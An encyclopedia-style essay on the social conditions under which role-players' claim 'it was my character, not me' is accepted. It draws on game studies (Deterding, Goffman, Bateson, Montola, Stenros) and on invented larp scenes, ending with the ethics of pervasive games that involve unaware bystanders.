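# When "It Was My Character, Not Me" Is Accepted: The Social Conditions of a Role-Play Alibi

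## What a role-play alibi is and who grants it

In a role-playing game, each participant takes on a fictional character and decides what that character says and does. In the tabletop form, a handful of people sit together and describe their characters' actions, while one of them, the game master, presents the fictional world and rules on what happens in it. In live-action role-play, or larp, players physically act out their characters, often in costume and in a place that stands in for the fictional one. They have no full script, and usually their only audience is one another.

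A player has a job, friends and a reputation outside the game, while what their character does happens only in the fiction. But when a player's pirate insults a cabin boy, one real person says the insult and another hears it. The journalist Lizzie Stark writes in *Performing the Real* that a player never fully becomes the character. The ordinary person stays inside the role, and in nearly a decade of larping she had yet to meet a player who could not tell the two apart. Anyone who hears the insult can therefore take it as the pirate's or as the player's. Role-players have stock phrases for attributing such acts to the character, including one that Kjell Hedgard Hugaas records in *Bleed and Identity*, "That was not me; it was my character." Game scholars call the protection that players claim with such a phrase an alibi.

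### Deflecting an inference

In court, an alibi is a plea that the accused was elsewhere when the act took place, while in everyday speech it is any excuse or pretext. The game researcher Sebastian Deterding (2018) starts from these senses in *Alibis for Adult Play* and defines an alibi more exactly as "a motivational account that deflects negative inference from displayed behavior to a person's identity".

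"Account" is used here as the sociologists Scott and Lyman use it in *Accounts* (1968), to mean a statement people make to explain untoward behaviour. They sort accounts into excuses and justifications. People who offer an excuse admit that the act was bad but deny full responsibility for it, while people who offer a justification accept responsibility but deny that the act was bad. "It was my character" fits neither very well. The pirate's player is claiming that she was doing something other than what it looked like, not that she couldn't control what she said or that the cabin boy's player deserved it.

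The rest of the definition describes how an account can block an inference. An observer takes something a person did as a sign of what that person is like. The account then supplies another reason for the act, one that a decent person could have had, so the observer can no longer safely infer the person's character from it. Unlike with a courtroom alibi, nobody disputes that the role-player did it, and thirty people may have watched her.

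Deterding holds that the account may be true or false, spoken or unspoken, as long as it gives plausible deniability. His example is an adult who builds a model railway with a child. The account "quality family time" deflects the suspicion that the adult secretly still wants to play with trains, even if the suspicion is correct. An alibi therefore does not prove innocence. A player with a real grudge and a player without one can say the same words after the same scene, and both may get the same protection.

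Deterding studies embarrassment among adults, which leads him to distinguish an alibi *for* play from an alibi *of* play. An alibi for play excuses the fact that someone is playing at all. Adults in Western societies expect one another to be responsible and productive, and they associate play with children, so adults who play often have to explain themselves. People say that they bought the games console for its DVD player, and game scholars joke that "this is all research". Deterding also cites an ethnography of a French video-game workshop for older women, who insisted among themselves that they played for pleasure but either hid the hobby from outsiders or gave them a prepared explanation.

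The alibi of play covers what people do inside the game once others have accepted that they are playing. In the party game Cards Against Humanity, players complete sentences with offensive cards, and so tell jokes they would not dare to tell as their own. An alibi for play explains why a grown woman spends her weekend dressed as a pirate, while an alibi of play explains why she called a man a coward during the game. A colleague may accept the first but not the second, thinking larp a sensible hobby but still concluding that this larper enjoys hurting people.

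### Twister, and how the word came into use

In Twister, players follow a spinner's instructions to put their hands and feet on the coloured circles of a plastic mat until they fall over. Cindy Poremba (2007), in *Critical Potential on the Brink of the Magic Circle*, observes that these rules do not explain the game's appeal. Twister brings players as close together as normally only intimate partners get, and it lets them say that they are just playing. Poremba uses the term "brink games" for games that use their status as "only a game" as a knowing, strategic gesture.

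A brink game needs the wink, because a clash between the rules of a game and the rules of polite life is not enough. Scrabble permits obscene words, but their meaning has no bearing on the score, and Poremba does not count it as a brink game. It becomes one when a player starts choosing suggestive words for the person across the board. She makes a similar point about Spin the Bottle, where the kissing is never entirely unreal and the players enjoy not being sure how real it would have to get before the game collapsed. The players in these cases only need to be able to say that the touch or the word means nothing, even though nobody sincerely believes it. In Twister, Deterding explains, a romantic touch carries the risk of an embarrassing rejection, and being able to say "the rules made me do it" removes that risk. In his account, the two kinds of alibi combine in Twister, since the players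 can also say that the host suggested the game as an icebreaker.

Poremba describes this without using the word "alibi". In 2010 Markus Montola, in *The Positive Negative Experience in Extreme Role-Playing*, took up her idea of brink play and wrote that in it the magic circle "serves as a social alibi for non-ordinary things". The magic circle is game scholars' usual name for the bounded space where a game's special rules apply. Stark credits the Danish larp designers Bjarke Pedersen and Jonas Trier Knudsen with popularizing the term "alibi" among larpers. She also applies it well beyond games, to masks, Halloween and alcohol.

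In Twister, the dial determines where a player puts her left hand, but the pirate's player has to decide what to shout at the cabin boy. Deterding remarks that improvisation in general gives people no script to hide behind, so others can read every act as a direct expression of the performer's personality and desires. Role-play falls somewhere between Twister and improvisation because the character supplies part of a script. How good an alibi the character supplies depends partly on how the player came by it. Stark imagines a larp that needs a serial killer. Players might be suspicious of someone who asked for the part, but not of someone who drew it out of a hat. Even then, the draw explains only why this person is playing a killer, and the player still invents what the killer says over dinner. The role-playing scholar Sarah Lynne Bowman (2022), in *Bleed*, adds that a character gives less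 alibi when its personality or circumstances resemble the player's own. In all these cases, the strength of the alibi seems to depend on how much of the act other people can attribute to something besides the player.

### A scene at a feast

Suppose thirty people spend a weekend in a rented manor, playing a larp about a quarrelsome royal court. Anna plays a duchess and Ben a young knight in her service. At the Saturday feast, the duchess tells the whole table that her knight ran away from his first battle and orders him to serve the wine on his knees. The courtiers laugh, and the knight obeys. On Sunday, Anna and Ben carry the benches out to the van together, and nobody in the group thinks Anna is cruel. If she had done the same to Ben at an office dinner, everyone at the table would have thought she was.

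Saying that Anna has an alibi can mean that the others accept her conduct as play, that they ought to accept it, or that she feels free of blame. Writers on role-play easily shift between these meanings. Hugaas describes alibi as a social contract under which players do not hold each other accountable for what their characters do, which concerns the others' acceptance. Bowman's encyclopedia entry describes it as psychological distance between player and character, which concerns Anna's own state of mind.

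Watching how Ben and the rest treat Anna on Sunday shows whether they accept the alibi. The answer may differ between groups. Montola interviewed players of two deliberately harrowing games and found that most felt close to at least some of their fellow players afterwards, though a few had bad feelings towards an antagonist for days. Outsiders could be harsher. One group of players told him that people who had not been there stigmatised them for the game, in a way that resembled victim blaming.

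Whether others *ought* to accept the alibi is a moral question, and a group can get it wrong. Hugaas warns that, in rare cases, players exploit the alibi to do things that are acceptable neither in the game nor outside it, and he insists that it gives nobody carte blanche. If Ben had told Anna on Friday that he could not bear public mockery, the other players, unaware of this, might laugh along on Saturday and accept an alibi they should have refused. People also reject alibis they should accept. Hugaas describes the Satanic Panic, an American campaign that began after a student's disappearance and later suicide in 1979–80. Fundamentalist campaigners linked tabletop role-play to witchcraft, demon worship and violence, but Hugaas writes that their claims did not survive for long. They treated what players did in a fiction as evidence of what those players were, by his account without good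 grounds.

Players may still have feelings about what happened in a game after it ends. Anna may lie awake on Saturday night feeling guilty about what her character did, and Ben may sincerely accept that she meant nothing by it but still not want to sit next to her at lunch. Role-players use the word *bleed* for the passage of feelings or attitudes between player and character, and Montola uses "indirect bleed" for cases such as a player's guilt over the deeds of a character who has no remorse. In an essay for the larp publisher By Night Studios, Bowman discusses the slogan "in-character does not equal out-of-character", which larpers use to distance themselves from what they did in play. She objects that it often leaves players alone with the feelings a game stirs up, as though those who have trouble with them had only themselves to blame. She also mentions friendships that end over a rivalry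 between two characters. Neither these feelings nor their absence shows whether Anna wronged Ben.

Deterding's definition concerns acceptance, that is, what observers conclude about a person. It does not address whether their conclusion is correct or how the person feels.

### Why Anna cannot grant it to herself

Anna can offer an account of her conduct, but whether it prevents the inference depends on the people who would otherwise have drawn it. Deterding argues more generally that an activity passes as legitimate play only when the people present acknowledge it as play, either by joining in or by paying it no particular attention. The courtiers who laugh at the knight are joining in, and a guest who goes on buttering his bread helps just as much by treating the scene as unremarkable.

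In Stark's example, she puts on a Mexican wrestler's mask and bellows at her husband to clean the kitchen or suffer the consequences. He does not take the threat seriously, though he may pretend to. If he did take it seriously and was frightened, she would simply have threatened her husband while wearing a mask. Her words and costume would be the same in both cases, so his response determines whether she was playing or threatening him.

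People also use alibis when they are alone. An adult who buys a colouring book may find it reassuring that the cover promises anti-stress therapy. Deterding's theory can explain this, because he holds that people feel embarrassed before imagined observers as well as real ones. The cover gives the buyer an excuse to offer the observers he imagines, but a real visitor who finds the book will decide for herself whether to accept it.

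Claiming to have been in character does not create an alibi, and an alibi can exist without the claim. At the feast nobody asks Anna to explain herself, and she never does. A man who abuses a stranger on a bus and then says he was in character has given an explicit explanation, but the stranger has no obligation to accept it. Indie Game Reading Club's *I'm Just Playing My Character*, written from a tabletop player's perspective, locates the most important part of the alibi in the "holding environment": the premise of the game, the ties between the people at the table, and the responsibilities and expectations they work within. No player can create these things alone.

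One person's acceptance also doesn't settle the matter for everyone. Ben can forgive Anna, or decide there is nothing to forgive, and his opinion matters a lot because he was the one on his knees. But he can't decide for the waiter who saw it from the kitchen door, or for Anna's sister when she comes across a video of it.

### Four conditions

The feast is acceptable partly because the people at it share a frame, an understanding of what kind of situation they are in. They all know this is a larp, so they can read the scene as a duchess shaming a knight. (The sociologist Erving Goffman called it *keying* when people turn a serious activity into play with everyone's knowledge.) Ben is also a consenting co-player. He knew the game had cruel nobles in it, he chose to come, and he could have stopped the scene. Johanna Koljonen's *Larp Safety Design Fundamentals* (2020) bases safe larp design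 on these two powers, to opt in beforehand and to opt out during play. The consequences are also limited. Ben's knees may ache, but he loses no job, money or friends. Finally, the gowns, goblets and invented titles visibly mark the scene as play, so someone who walks in halfway through may be able to work out what is going on.

The division into four conditions is specific to this reference. Scholars and designers discuss all four, but they name and group them in various ways.

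All four conditions help an alibi stop people from drawing conclusions about Anna from what her character does. If Ben thinks she is speaking for herself, he has no other way to interpret the insult. If he knows it is a game but never agreed to this sort of treatment, the fiction explains why the duchess was cruel to the knight, but not why Anna was willing to put Ben through it. If his employer is at the table, and Anna knows he will lose a promotion over the story about the battle, she has gone ahead knowing that it will harm Ben himself. And if everyone is in jeans and using their own first names, the waiter at the kitchen door just sees a woman degrading a man.

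The conditions depend on one another. Ben cannot agree to a game that he does not know is going on, so his consent depends on the shared frame, and the costumes help everyone remember that frame through a long evening. The importance of each condition also varies from person to person. Ben hardly needs the costumes to know that this is a larp, since he put on his own doublet that afternoon, but the waiter has nothing else to go by.

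## How players come to share one frame

At the feast, Ben and Anna both know that they are at a larp, and each can rely on the other knowing it. Game scholars call this shared understanding a frame, a term they take from Erving Goffman, who wrote in 1961 that games place a frame around events and that the frame determines what sense people make of everything inside it. Chess players treat a cardboard king as they would a gold one, because the material has no bearing on the game. Other outside facts do affect the game, but in a converted form. For example, a person's standing in the group may get them a better character, as Jaakko Stenros notes in *In Defence of a Magic Circle*, a review of scholarship on the boundaries of play. Anna may be Ben's landlady, which everyone ignores for the weekend, and she may have got the part of the duchess because she has been in the group longest.

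In *Frame Analysis* (1974), Goffman distinguished two ways of giving an activity a meaning it would not ordinarily have. One is keying, as in make-believe, contests and ceremonies. The other is fabrication, in which one or more people manage a situation to give others a false belief about what is going on. Stenros explains the difference using the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's work on the signal "this is play". People who key an activity send the right signal to everyone involved, while people who fabricate deliberately mislead some of them.

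Suppose Ben has never heard of larp, and a friend has brought him to the manor for what he believes is dinner with some eccentric aristocrats. He kneels because he thinks the duchess is real and will have him thrown out. Anna speaks the same words as before, and twenty-nine people at the table share a frame in which her cruelty is part of the game. Ben doesn't share it, so he thinks she is being cruel to him. When he finds out the truth, he may well think worse of her, because everyone else at the table knew.

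### From a known activity to a running game

People can hardly see an act as part of a game if they don't know that such games exist. Deterding therefore makes an established frame his first condition for adults to play without embarrassment. People must understand that baseball, for instance, is "a thing" and that adults may do it. Otherwise, a man swinging a bat at nothing looks odd. Even an established frame covers only certain people at certain times. A commuter may play a game on her phone, but a member of parliament may not do so during a debate. There are also subjects that a group won't accept as play. Many people, for example, feel that a game about the Holocaust trivialises it.

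Players can know what type of activity they are joining and still expect different things from it. *Definitions of RPGs* points out that role-players may want to tell a story, inhabit a role, simulate a world or achieve goals under the rules. Even if Anna and Ben each had ten years' experience, Ben could arrive expecting a contest of wits that somebody wins, while Anna expects a tragedy. A good invitation narrows down these expectations before players start preparing.

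Deterding imagines what happens without a shared frame. Players on an underground train suddenly draw the conductor into their game. Until then she knew exactly what to do, but now she must choose between looking like a spoilsport and looking like a clumsy novice who neglects her job. She may well realise that the strangers are playing without knowing what game it is or what they expect of her.

Groups then talk about tone and rules. Players constantly fill in what nobody has described, and they fill it in differently, so game masters often explain the genre and style of play beforehand, as Montola writes in *The Invisible Rules of Role-Playing* (2009). Otherwise, a player who reads everything in a horror game as comedy can push the game in that direction, intentionally or not. *Uninformed Consent in TTRPGs* (Femia, 2025) analysed social media discussions of how game masters treat their players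 and found frequent communication problems, many over consent and safety. People are probably more likely to post about a disastrous game than an uneventful one, so we can't tell from these discussions how often such talk fails.

During play, participants keep the frame going by acting on it. *The Game Frame* (Deterding, 2009) describes a self-correcting interplay of attention, interpretation and action. Ben attends to the duchess's goblet and ignores the fire-exit sign above her head. He interprets her order as an order to the knight and acts on it by kneeling. Anna sees him kneel, concludes that he has understood her, and carries on as the duchess. If he had frowned and asked whether she was feeling all right, she would have had reason to stop.

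People sometimes misread one another, as when someone takes a serious remark for a joke. Deterding, following Goffman, calls this "misframing". Players can absorb many small disruptions without leaving the fiction. If Ben mentions the dishwasher, another player can ask, in character as a courtier, what manner of sorcerer that is. According to Sarah Wanenchak, Goffman thought people ordinarily call this skill "charm, tact, or presence of mind".

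Bigger contradictions force players to negotiate openly. In Montola's account, they do so when they discover that their pictures of the game world clash. The game master often leads, and the players typically end up changing what has happened in the fiction. A group can decide afterwards that the knight never ran from the battle, but it can't change the fact that Anna shouted at Ben, so the players can only explain to each other what the shouting meant.

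### One sentence, three levels

In *Shared Fantasy* (1983), the sociologist Gary Alan Fine distinguished three levels at which role-players interact. In Montola's summary, they are people at the social level, players in the game, and characters in the fiction.

Suppose four friends are playing a role-playing game, and Carla says to Dev, "You'd be an idiot to open that door." At the level of the characters, a dwarf is warning a thief in a dungeon. At the level of the players, Carla is giving Dev tactical advice, because she has worked out that his thief has too few points left to survive a trap. At the level of the persons, she has called a friend an idiot in front of two others.

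If Dev takes offence and Carla answers that it was her character talking, she is assigning the sentence to the fiction. But one sentence can operate at several levels. Carla can speak in the dwarf's voice, give sound advice and enjoy calling Dev an idiot all at once. In Montola's larp example, the levels conflict when a player sprints past someone whose character is supposed to be the faster runner. Other larpers consider this poor sportsmanship because the player has relied on his own speed when only his character's should count.

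Quarrels can also move from one level to another. Montola says a conflict typically begins between characters, the players turn to the rules to settle it, and occasionally they start arguing about the rules as people. If Carla calls someone an idiot at that point, she can no longer attribute the insult to the dwarf.

Players therefore have to keep the levels apart themselves. *Role Playing and Playing Roles* (2004), a study based on about ninety hours of observation and forty interviews with thirty role-players, describes them as actively negotiating the boundaries between person, player and persona. They can do this because the game rarely absorbs them completely. Goffman's example, which Stenros retells, is a bowler who turns round after a bad shot and pulls a face to let his friends know that he usually bowls better. The grimace doesn't affect the score, but he uses it to manage what his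 friends think of him while the game goes on. Carla could do the same with a quick grin at Dev.

### A mood, a contract and a place

Stenros separates three meanings of being "in the magic circle", which can refer to a person's state of mind, an agreement among several people, or a place. He calls the state of mind a psychological bubble, an idea he takes from the psychologist Michael Apter. A person in the bubble feels playful and protected from the world's problems, whether or not she is actually safe. Stenros keeps the term "magic circle" for the social contract that players negotiate, openly or tacitly, when they play together. He calls the place an arena, which a culture recognises as meant for play even when it is empty, such as a tennis court. An arena can also be something other than a physical place, such as April Fool's Day.

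At the manor, one of these can easily be present without another. By eleven on Saturday night, Ben's feet hurt and he is thinking about his train. He no longer feels playful, but he is still taking part, and the others can still treat his actions as the knight's. According to Stenros, once players have made the contract, they don't all have to stay playful, although if enough of them stop, one may ask whether they are still playing. On Friday afternoon, the throne and banners are already up, but nobody has begun to play. If Anna walks in with her suitcase and orders Ben to his knees, the throne doesn't make the order her character's.

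Suppose Anna and Ben also work together. On Monday, Anna is still in high spirits and greets Ben across the office as the coward who ran from his first battle. It feels like play to her, but Ben hasn't agreed to play at work, and their colleagues have never heard of the duchess.

Anna's mood may be the real reason for what she did, but Ben and their colleagues have only her word for it. On Saturday, Ben didn't have to take her word for the agreement because he had helped make it. A private mindset can make an act feel like play to the person doing it, but it gives nobody else a reason to treat it as play.

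The performance scholar Richard Schechner describes "dark play", in which players send no signal that they are playing and may not be sure of it themselves. An act may even become play in hindsight, when someone retells it. Stenros accepts dark play as an example of play that people do not share. Anna could therefore have been playing on Monday, in Schechner's sense, without having an alibi. The possibility of turning an act into play afterwards also helps explain why people distrust "I was only joking" when they first hear it after the damage is done.

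In a passage that Stenros quotes, Montola calls the magic circle "a metaphor and a ritualistic contract" under which players may not bring outside motives and personal histories into the game, or take the game's events back into ordinary life. The alibi therefore seems to depend on promises from both players. Ben agrees not to hold the feast against Anna, and Anna agrees not to use the feast to pursue a grievance against him. If she invented the story about the battle because he had been promoted over her, she has broken her promise, and he has a good reason to stop keeping his. Stenros adds that in practice players often do bring outside motives and histories into the game, and the others may negotiate about it or pretend not to notice.

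The Finnish role-player Toni Sihvonen had described a similar contract in 1997. He thought it rested on trust and was hard to establish fully, because familiar faces and memorable characters have a lasting effect on players.

None of these writers needs the game to be fully separate from the rest of life. Eric Zimmerman, who co-wrote the textbook that popularized the term "magic circle", complains in *Jerked Around by the Magic Circle* (2012) that critics keep attacking a strict separation that nobody defends. He describes a chess set in his flat. While he and a visitor chat over coffee, either of them can fiddle with the pieces. Once they start a game, it matters which square a piece stands on and who may move it. They are still friends with a history, which affects how they play. In the same way, Ben can hear the duchess insult the knight without forgetting that Anna is his friend.

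### Who says what the game is

In most role-playing games, one party to the contract has much more say than the others. Montola treats it as part of role-playing that participants divide up the power to define the game world and recognise the resulting hierarchy, which can range from an all-powerful game master to a group with no final authority. When a game master declares that it is raining, it rains in the game world. Players often tacitly let the game master resolve crises between participants as well.

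This authority has a limit because, in Montola's account, all power inside the game depends on the participants' willingness to play. The organiser of the feast can rule that the queen has commanded the knight to kneel, but once Ben has stopped playing, she can't make him a player again by ruling that he is one. How easily he can tell her that he has stopped probably depends on the group. In *At the Head of the Table*, White, LaLone and Mizer (2022) studied how fans depict game masters in their discussions. In some depictions the game master and players talk with each other, in others the game master does the talking, and the relationship may or may not be adversarial.

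A participant can also gain authority without having a formal role. Julie Tremblay, in *Assigning Expert Authority to the Dominant Player in Role-Playing Games* (2025), illustrates this with an imaginary session of *Dungeons & Dragons*. Billy is the game master, and Phil, Tom and Kim are the players. Tom wants to spend his turn searching because that suits his character. Phil interrupts and argues that Tom should attack, since his cleric has the strongest spells. Kim says nothing at first, then nods along with Phil, and Tom gives in.

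Tremblay divides the process into four steps that overlap in practice. In *distribution*, Phil recites rules from memory and comes across as an expert, so the others grant him authority, whether or not he knows more than they do. *Reinforcement* comes from the way he interrupts, argues and lists facts. Drawing on earlier research, Tremblay links these habits to masculine speech and to an impression of expertise. Phil then uses his authority to narrow Tom's choices (*affirmation*), and the others confirm that authority by going along with him (*validation*). He may take Kim's silence as consent. Over time, everyone comes to expect to play the way he prefers.

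Tremblay allows that Phil may do no harm, since Tom and Kim might welcome some direction. A game master's veto doesn't solve the problem, because when Billy overrules Phil later in the session on a point about Kim's turn, Phil keeps his standing with the group and can interfere again. The argument is theoretical and uses an invented table, so it shows how a group could end up with one player's frame but not how often this happens.

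Tremblay also criticises Montola for supposing that participants have similar amounts of power. This seems only partly fair, because Montola makes that remark about how every player fills in undescribed details, and elsewhere in the same paper he discusses how unevenly groups distribute power and information. But Tremblay is right that Montola says little about players who gain influence through confidence rather than an appointed role.

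A dominant player's frame can be mistaken for a shared one, which makes an alibi based on it easier to dispute. Suppose Anna is a veteran and this is Ben's first larp. On Friday she tells the newcomers that court games are always brutal, and nobody contradicts her. If on Sunday she cites that silence as proof that everyone understood the game the same way, Ben can reply that he didn't know he was allowed to disagree.

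### Agreement that is tacit and incomplete

A sceptic could argue that players never share a frame, because they never say aloud most of what they supposedly agree on. Montola holds that every participant understands the game world differently and that nobody can know all of it, since each player adds thoughts and details that the others never hear.

Montola argues that differences in what players imagine cause no trouble as long as they lead to the same results in play, and that players have to reconcile them only once someone notices a contradiction. Ben may imagine a moat around the castle while Anna imagines a cliff, and they could play all weekend without finding out. For the scene with the wine, they only need to understand that the game is still running, that Anna is speaking as the duchess, and that a duchess in this game might shame a knight in public. Nobody has to say these things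 aloud. If Ben's knight spent Friday evening humiliating a page in a similar way, Anna has decent evidence that he knows what sort of court this is.

A weakness of this reply is that players can disagree about an act without knowing it until somebody performs it. Ben may have thought that "cruel nobles" meant cutting remarks, and everything on Friday may have fitted both his idea of the game and Anna's harsher one. If so, the order to kneel was the first event they disagreed about, and a smooth Friday is no evidence that they had agreed about it. The other players would need evidence closer to the scene, such as what the organiser said about humiliation at the briefing. They would also have to ask how free Ben was to object, since a newcomer's silence is weaker evidence of agreement than a veteran's.

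### Ben thinks the game has ended

Suppose the organiser has announced that a bell will end the game at midnight. At ten, a bell rings in the village. Ben takes it for the signal, unbuttons his doublet and sits down next to Anna. "Thank God that's over," he says. "I'm not brave enough for this." Anna thinks he is speaking as a knight about a battle. She tells the whole table that he is a coward and orders him to serve the wine on his knees, and the courtiers laugh.

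Nobody has tried to deceive Ben, so this is a misframing and not a fabrication. But he believes he has just admitted something to a friend and that she has mocked him for it in front of twenty-eight people. At that moment he has no reason to think Anna is speaking as the duchess, however playful she feels.

Then a courtier tells Ben about the village bell. He can now reconsider without relying on Anna's description of her own state of mind. He can check that the game was due to run until midnight, that the organiser had not ended it early, and that everyone else was still in character. Anna had good grounds for believing that he was too. Her defence is now closer to an ordinary excuse, since she admits that she humiliated Ben himself but says she didn't know it. If he believes her, he can't conclude from the scene that she is cruel, although she may still owe him an apology.

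The case changes if Anna notices the open doublet, realises what Ben must be thinking, and carries on because his confusion makes the scene funnier. She did not cause his mistake, but she is now keeping it going for her own purposes, which comes very close to what Goffman calls fabrication. The courtiers can all honestly tell Ben that it was part of the game, but Anna knew as she carried on that he didn't realise this.

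## How outsiders can tell that it is play

Unlike Ben, a woman who glances through the manor window on an evening walk has no courtier to ask whether the game is still running. She has to judge from what she sees and hears whether one person is degrading another.

In January 1952, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson went to a zoo in San Francisco to find out whether animals recognise their own signals as signals. He saw two young monkeys playing there (Bateson, 1972, *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*). Their movements were similar to those of a fight but not quite the same, and he could tell that the monkeys weren't fighting and didn't think they were. He reasoned that they could only play like this if they were exchanging signals that meant "this is play". He calls such signals metacommunicative because they concern the relationship between those communicating. People also mostly leave these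 signals unspoken.

Bateson's best-known example is a playful nip between monkeys. The nip stands for a bite, but it doesn't mean what a bite would mean, for instance that one monkey is attacking the other. The bite is also fictional, since neither monkey has bitten the other. In the same way, the duchess's insult stands for a noblewoman's insult to her servant, but it doesn't mean that Anna despises Ben, and the noblewoman is fictional.

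Bateson thought that this signal had the form of a logical paradox. He pictured a frame around a set of messages, one of which is that every statement inside the frame is untrue. That message is also inside the frame, so if it is true, it must be false. He knew that logicians had a rule against such statements, but he thought it would be bad natural history to expect mammals to communicate as logicians would like.

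A playful nip has to resemble a bite or there would be no game, so the more convincingly people play, the easier it is for onlookers to mistake their play for the real thing. Threats make play even harder to recognize. Bateson points out that a clenched fist isn't a punch either, but it refers to a punch that may follow. An onlooker who can see that nobody has hit anyone yet must therefore still decide whether she is watching a game or the start of a fight.

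Even people who know a ritual well can misread it. Bateson cites the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown on the Andaman Islands, where two sides made peace by giving each other ceremonial freedom to strike. Participants were always liable to mistake the ritual blows for real ones, which turned the ceremony into a battle. They made this mistake even though they knew that everyone had come to make peace and what the blows were supposed to mean, which a passer-by would not have known.

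### What an onlooker can learn from a marker

Players therefore give onlookers more signs that it is play. Goffman calls explicit signs that set an activity apart "brackets", and Deterding applies the term to games in public places. Most people don't know that such games exist, so organisers often hold them as part of a festival, with signposts and police tape. Passers-by who have never seen the game still know that people do odd things at festivals. The signposts probably matter more than the tape, since police also tape off crime scenes.

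Some markers help an onlooker see that play is under way. Stenros relays a list from the play researchers Brian Sutton-Smith and Diana Kelly-Byrne that includes exaggeration, repetition, special voices, props and settings. The two researchers thought that players needed these cues too, because play often breaks down into anxiety or violence when participants forget they are playing. Exaggeration is especially useful to a stranger because she can notice it without knowing the game. If the duchess rolls her r's and sweeps her sleeve across the table, the woman at the window may guess that she is acting. If the larp were about a modern office and Anna spoke in her normal voice, the woman would have few signs that Anna was acting.

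An outsider may know that there is a game without knowing who is in it. At the feast, a man in a white shirt carrying a tray could be a player or the caterer's waiter. Players in city larps have the same problem with strangers. In a chapter of Fritzon and Wrigstad's *Role, Play, Art* (2006), Markus Montola and Staffan Jonsson describe street games in which players are vampires living secretly among humans. If a bartender wears no badge, the players treat him as scenery. They can buy drinks from him in character, but they try to hide the game from him. The badges help players leave him alone, though he may not know what they are for.

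Masks complicate how outsiders judge play because they signal that someone is playing but also hide who it is. Deterding saw masked audience members behave with much less inhibition than usual at immersive theatre productions, where spectators wander around inside the performance. Even if onlookers don't believe that a masked man behaving badly is playing, the mask protects his reputation because they can't hold the behaviour against him later without knowing who he is.

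Other markers show where play stops. Apter, whom Stenros quotes, mentions the arch around a theatre stage, the railings around a park and the boundary line on a cricket pitch. A person on the far side of the line can usually tell that she is only watching. A final whistle or a falling curtain marks when play ends, although people can mistake an unrelated sound for the end, as Ben found out with the village bell.

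An onlooker most urgently needs to know whether a player has stepped out of character. If the man on his knees shouts "Stop, please!", the plea may be the knight's or Ben's. Larpers can agree on a safe word that a player says to leave the fiction. In *Momentum*, a larp in Stockholm in 2006, it was the rhetorical term "prosopopeia", which nobody is likely to say by accident. But an unusual safe word is also harder for a stranger to understand. She would probably be alarmed by the knight's "Stop, please!" and ignore "prosopopeia", although that is the word Ben would use when he needed people to listen.

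All these markers depend on what the onlooker already knows. The foreword to *Think Larp* (2011), by Henriksen, Bierlich and colleagues, summarises Maya Müller's historical study of larp in Denmark. People there once associated larp with decay, devil worship and even murder, but these associations gradually faded as it became part of mainstream youth culture. In the earlier period, an outsider who recognised larpers by their cloaks might have been more worried as a result.

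### Keeping some people from seeing it

Players can also avoid the problem by choosing who sees them. Deterding observes that adults usually play at home, and that groups who are shy about singing karaoke rent a closed cabin. He treats this mainly as a way for players to avoid disapproval, but privacy also spares other people a scene that might upset them. By renting a manor, the organiser of the feast has kept out everyone except the catering staff, whom she could brief on Friday before anyone is in costume.

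Nobody can control who comes by in public, but players can gather people who approve of what they are doing, as they do at a festival. Deterding writes that a person in costume feels normal among hundreds of others in costume. A newcomer can also judge the scene by how others react. If ten people walk past a shouting match without turning their heads, she may conclude there is nothing to worry about. This is weak evidence, because the ten may know no more than she does or may be players themselves.

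### Games that hide that they are games

Some designers have removed the markers. Pervasive games spread beyond the usual limits of place, time and participants, into streets, working days and encounters with people who haven't joined. Many follow a principle called "This Is Not A Game", under which everyone involved denies during play that they are playing. The principle comes from alternate reality games, which tell a story through websites, phone calls and other ordinary media.

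Montola and Jonsson describe one of the most thorough attempts to make a game look like ordinary life, *Prosopopeia*, which twelve people played in Stockholm for 52 hours in 2005. Its main rule was "Play the game as if it was real". Players applied through a web page that told them to try to forget about the project, and weeks later they got phone calls at night from distorted voices, supposedly of the dead. They played themselves, possessed by the ghosts of real historical people. The organisers mostly avoided props that stood for something else. When the story called for a new age festival, the players went to a real one. The organisers wanted a location to look the same to a player and a non-player, so an onlooker could not tell from the location that a game was under way.

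Many of the people around the players, including visitors to the new age festival, had no idea that there was a game. Each character also had a mission that involved outsiders. One player was to go to a mass and speak to a priest on behalf of a ghost who wanted to confess her sins, and another was to give a homeless person shelter for a night. The homeless person would at least have got a real bed, but the priest would unknowingly have offered real pastoral care for the sins of a character. Many players never carried out their missions, and the organisers didn't ask why in their questionnaire, so Montola and Jonsson couldn't analyse the missions further.

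A man came by while the players were at a cemetery, trying to contact the dead with a tape recorder. They talked to him at length about matters in the game because they thought he might be part of it, and afterwards they still didn't know whether he was. One player called this kind of uncertainty the best part. Montola and Jonsson explain that asking the man wouldn't have settled it, since the organisers could involve people without telling them. Bateson described this kind of game as built on the question "Is this play?" instead of the message "This is play". The players had agreed to that uncertainty, but the man presumably hadn't, and nobody recorded what he thought of the conversation.

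Even saying outright that it was a game no longer worked as a normal sign of play. In a tunnel, the players met a traumatised agent who kept insisting that it was only a game, which in the story was a symptom of his denial. The organisers also hinted that the characters might want to lie to outsiders by saying that their strange behaviour was part of a game. If an outsider asked, a player could therefore give a true answer while her character was lying. But a player who talked about the events with her boyfriend was not supposed to call them only a game.

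Stenros, Montola and colleagues (2007) report in *Play it for Real* that thirty people played the sequel, *Momentum*, for 36 days, this time as dead revolutionaries. They held a purification ritual outside the headquarters of a company that sold advertising space, and they marched through central Stockholm to honour the dead. Passers-by did have markers this time, but the banners marked a demonstration. Anyone who saw them would have known how to respond to a demonstration, but not that the demonstrators were in character.

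The designers wanted non-players in the game as spectators and participants, and spoke of using "real people as an interesting feedback system". They also advertised *Momentum* openly as a game before and after it ran, so players knew what they were signing up for and only had to pretend to have forgotten it. Someone who came across the ritual on the way to work didn't know that it was part of a game, or that players could step out of it with the safe word.

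The European research project behind both larps warned in a report that bystanders can't always distinguish game events from other events (quoted in Nova, 2008, *Bystander in ubiquitous computing*). The project suggested that bystanders should perhaps be able to choose between playing, ignoring the game and appreciating it as art, whether or not they know about it. But a person who doesn't know about the game can't make most of these choices. Someone who thinks a frightening ritual is real can't choose to appreciate it as art, although she can walk away.

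Harvey, in *You Mean It's Only a Game?*, questions the ethics of games that cross the line between players and non-players while hiding that they are games. She objects that people who praise the engaging experience of including non-players don't say whose experience they mean, and that proposed safeguards protect the players. She thinks people have to enter play explicitly. The evidence from the two larps supports her first complaint. Montola and Jonsson used a player questionnaire, and Stenros and colleagues list surveys, interviews and diaries from players, along with observation and surveillance of the game. These sources can show that mixing a game with ordinary life excites players, but they provide little evidence about whether it was harmless to everyone else.

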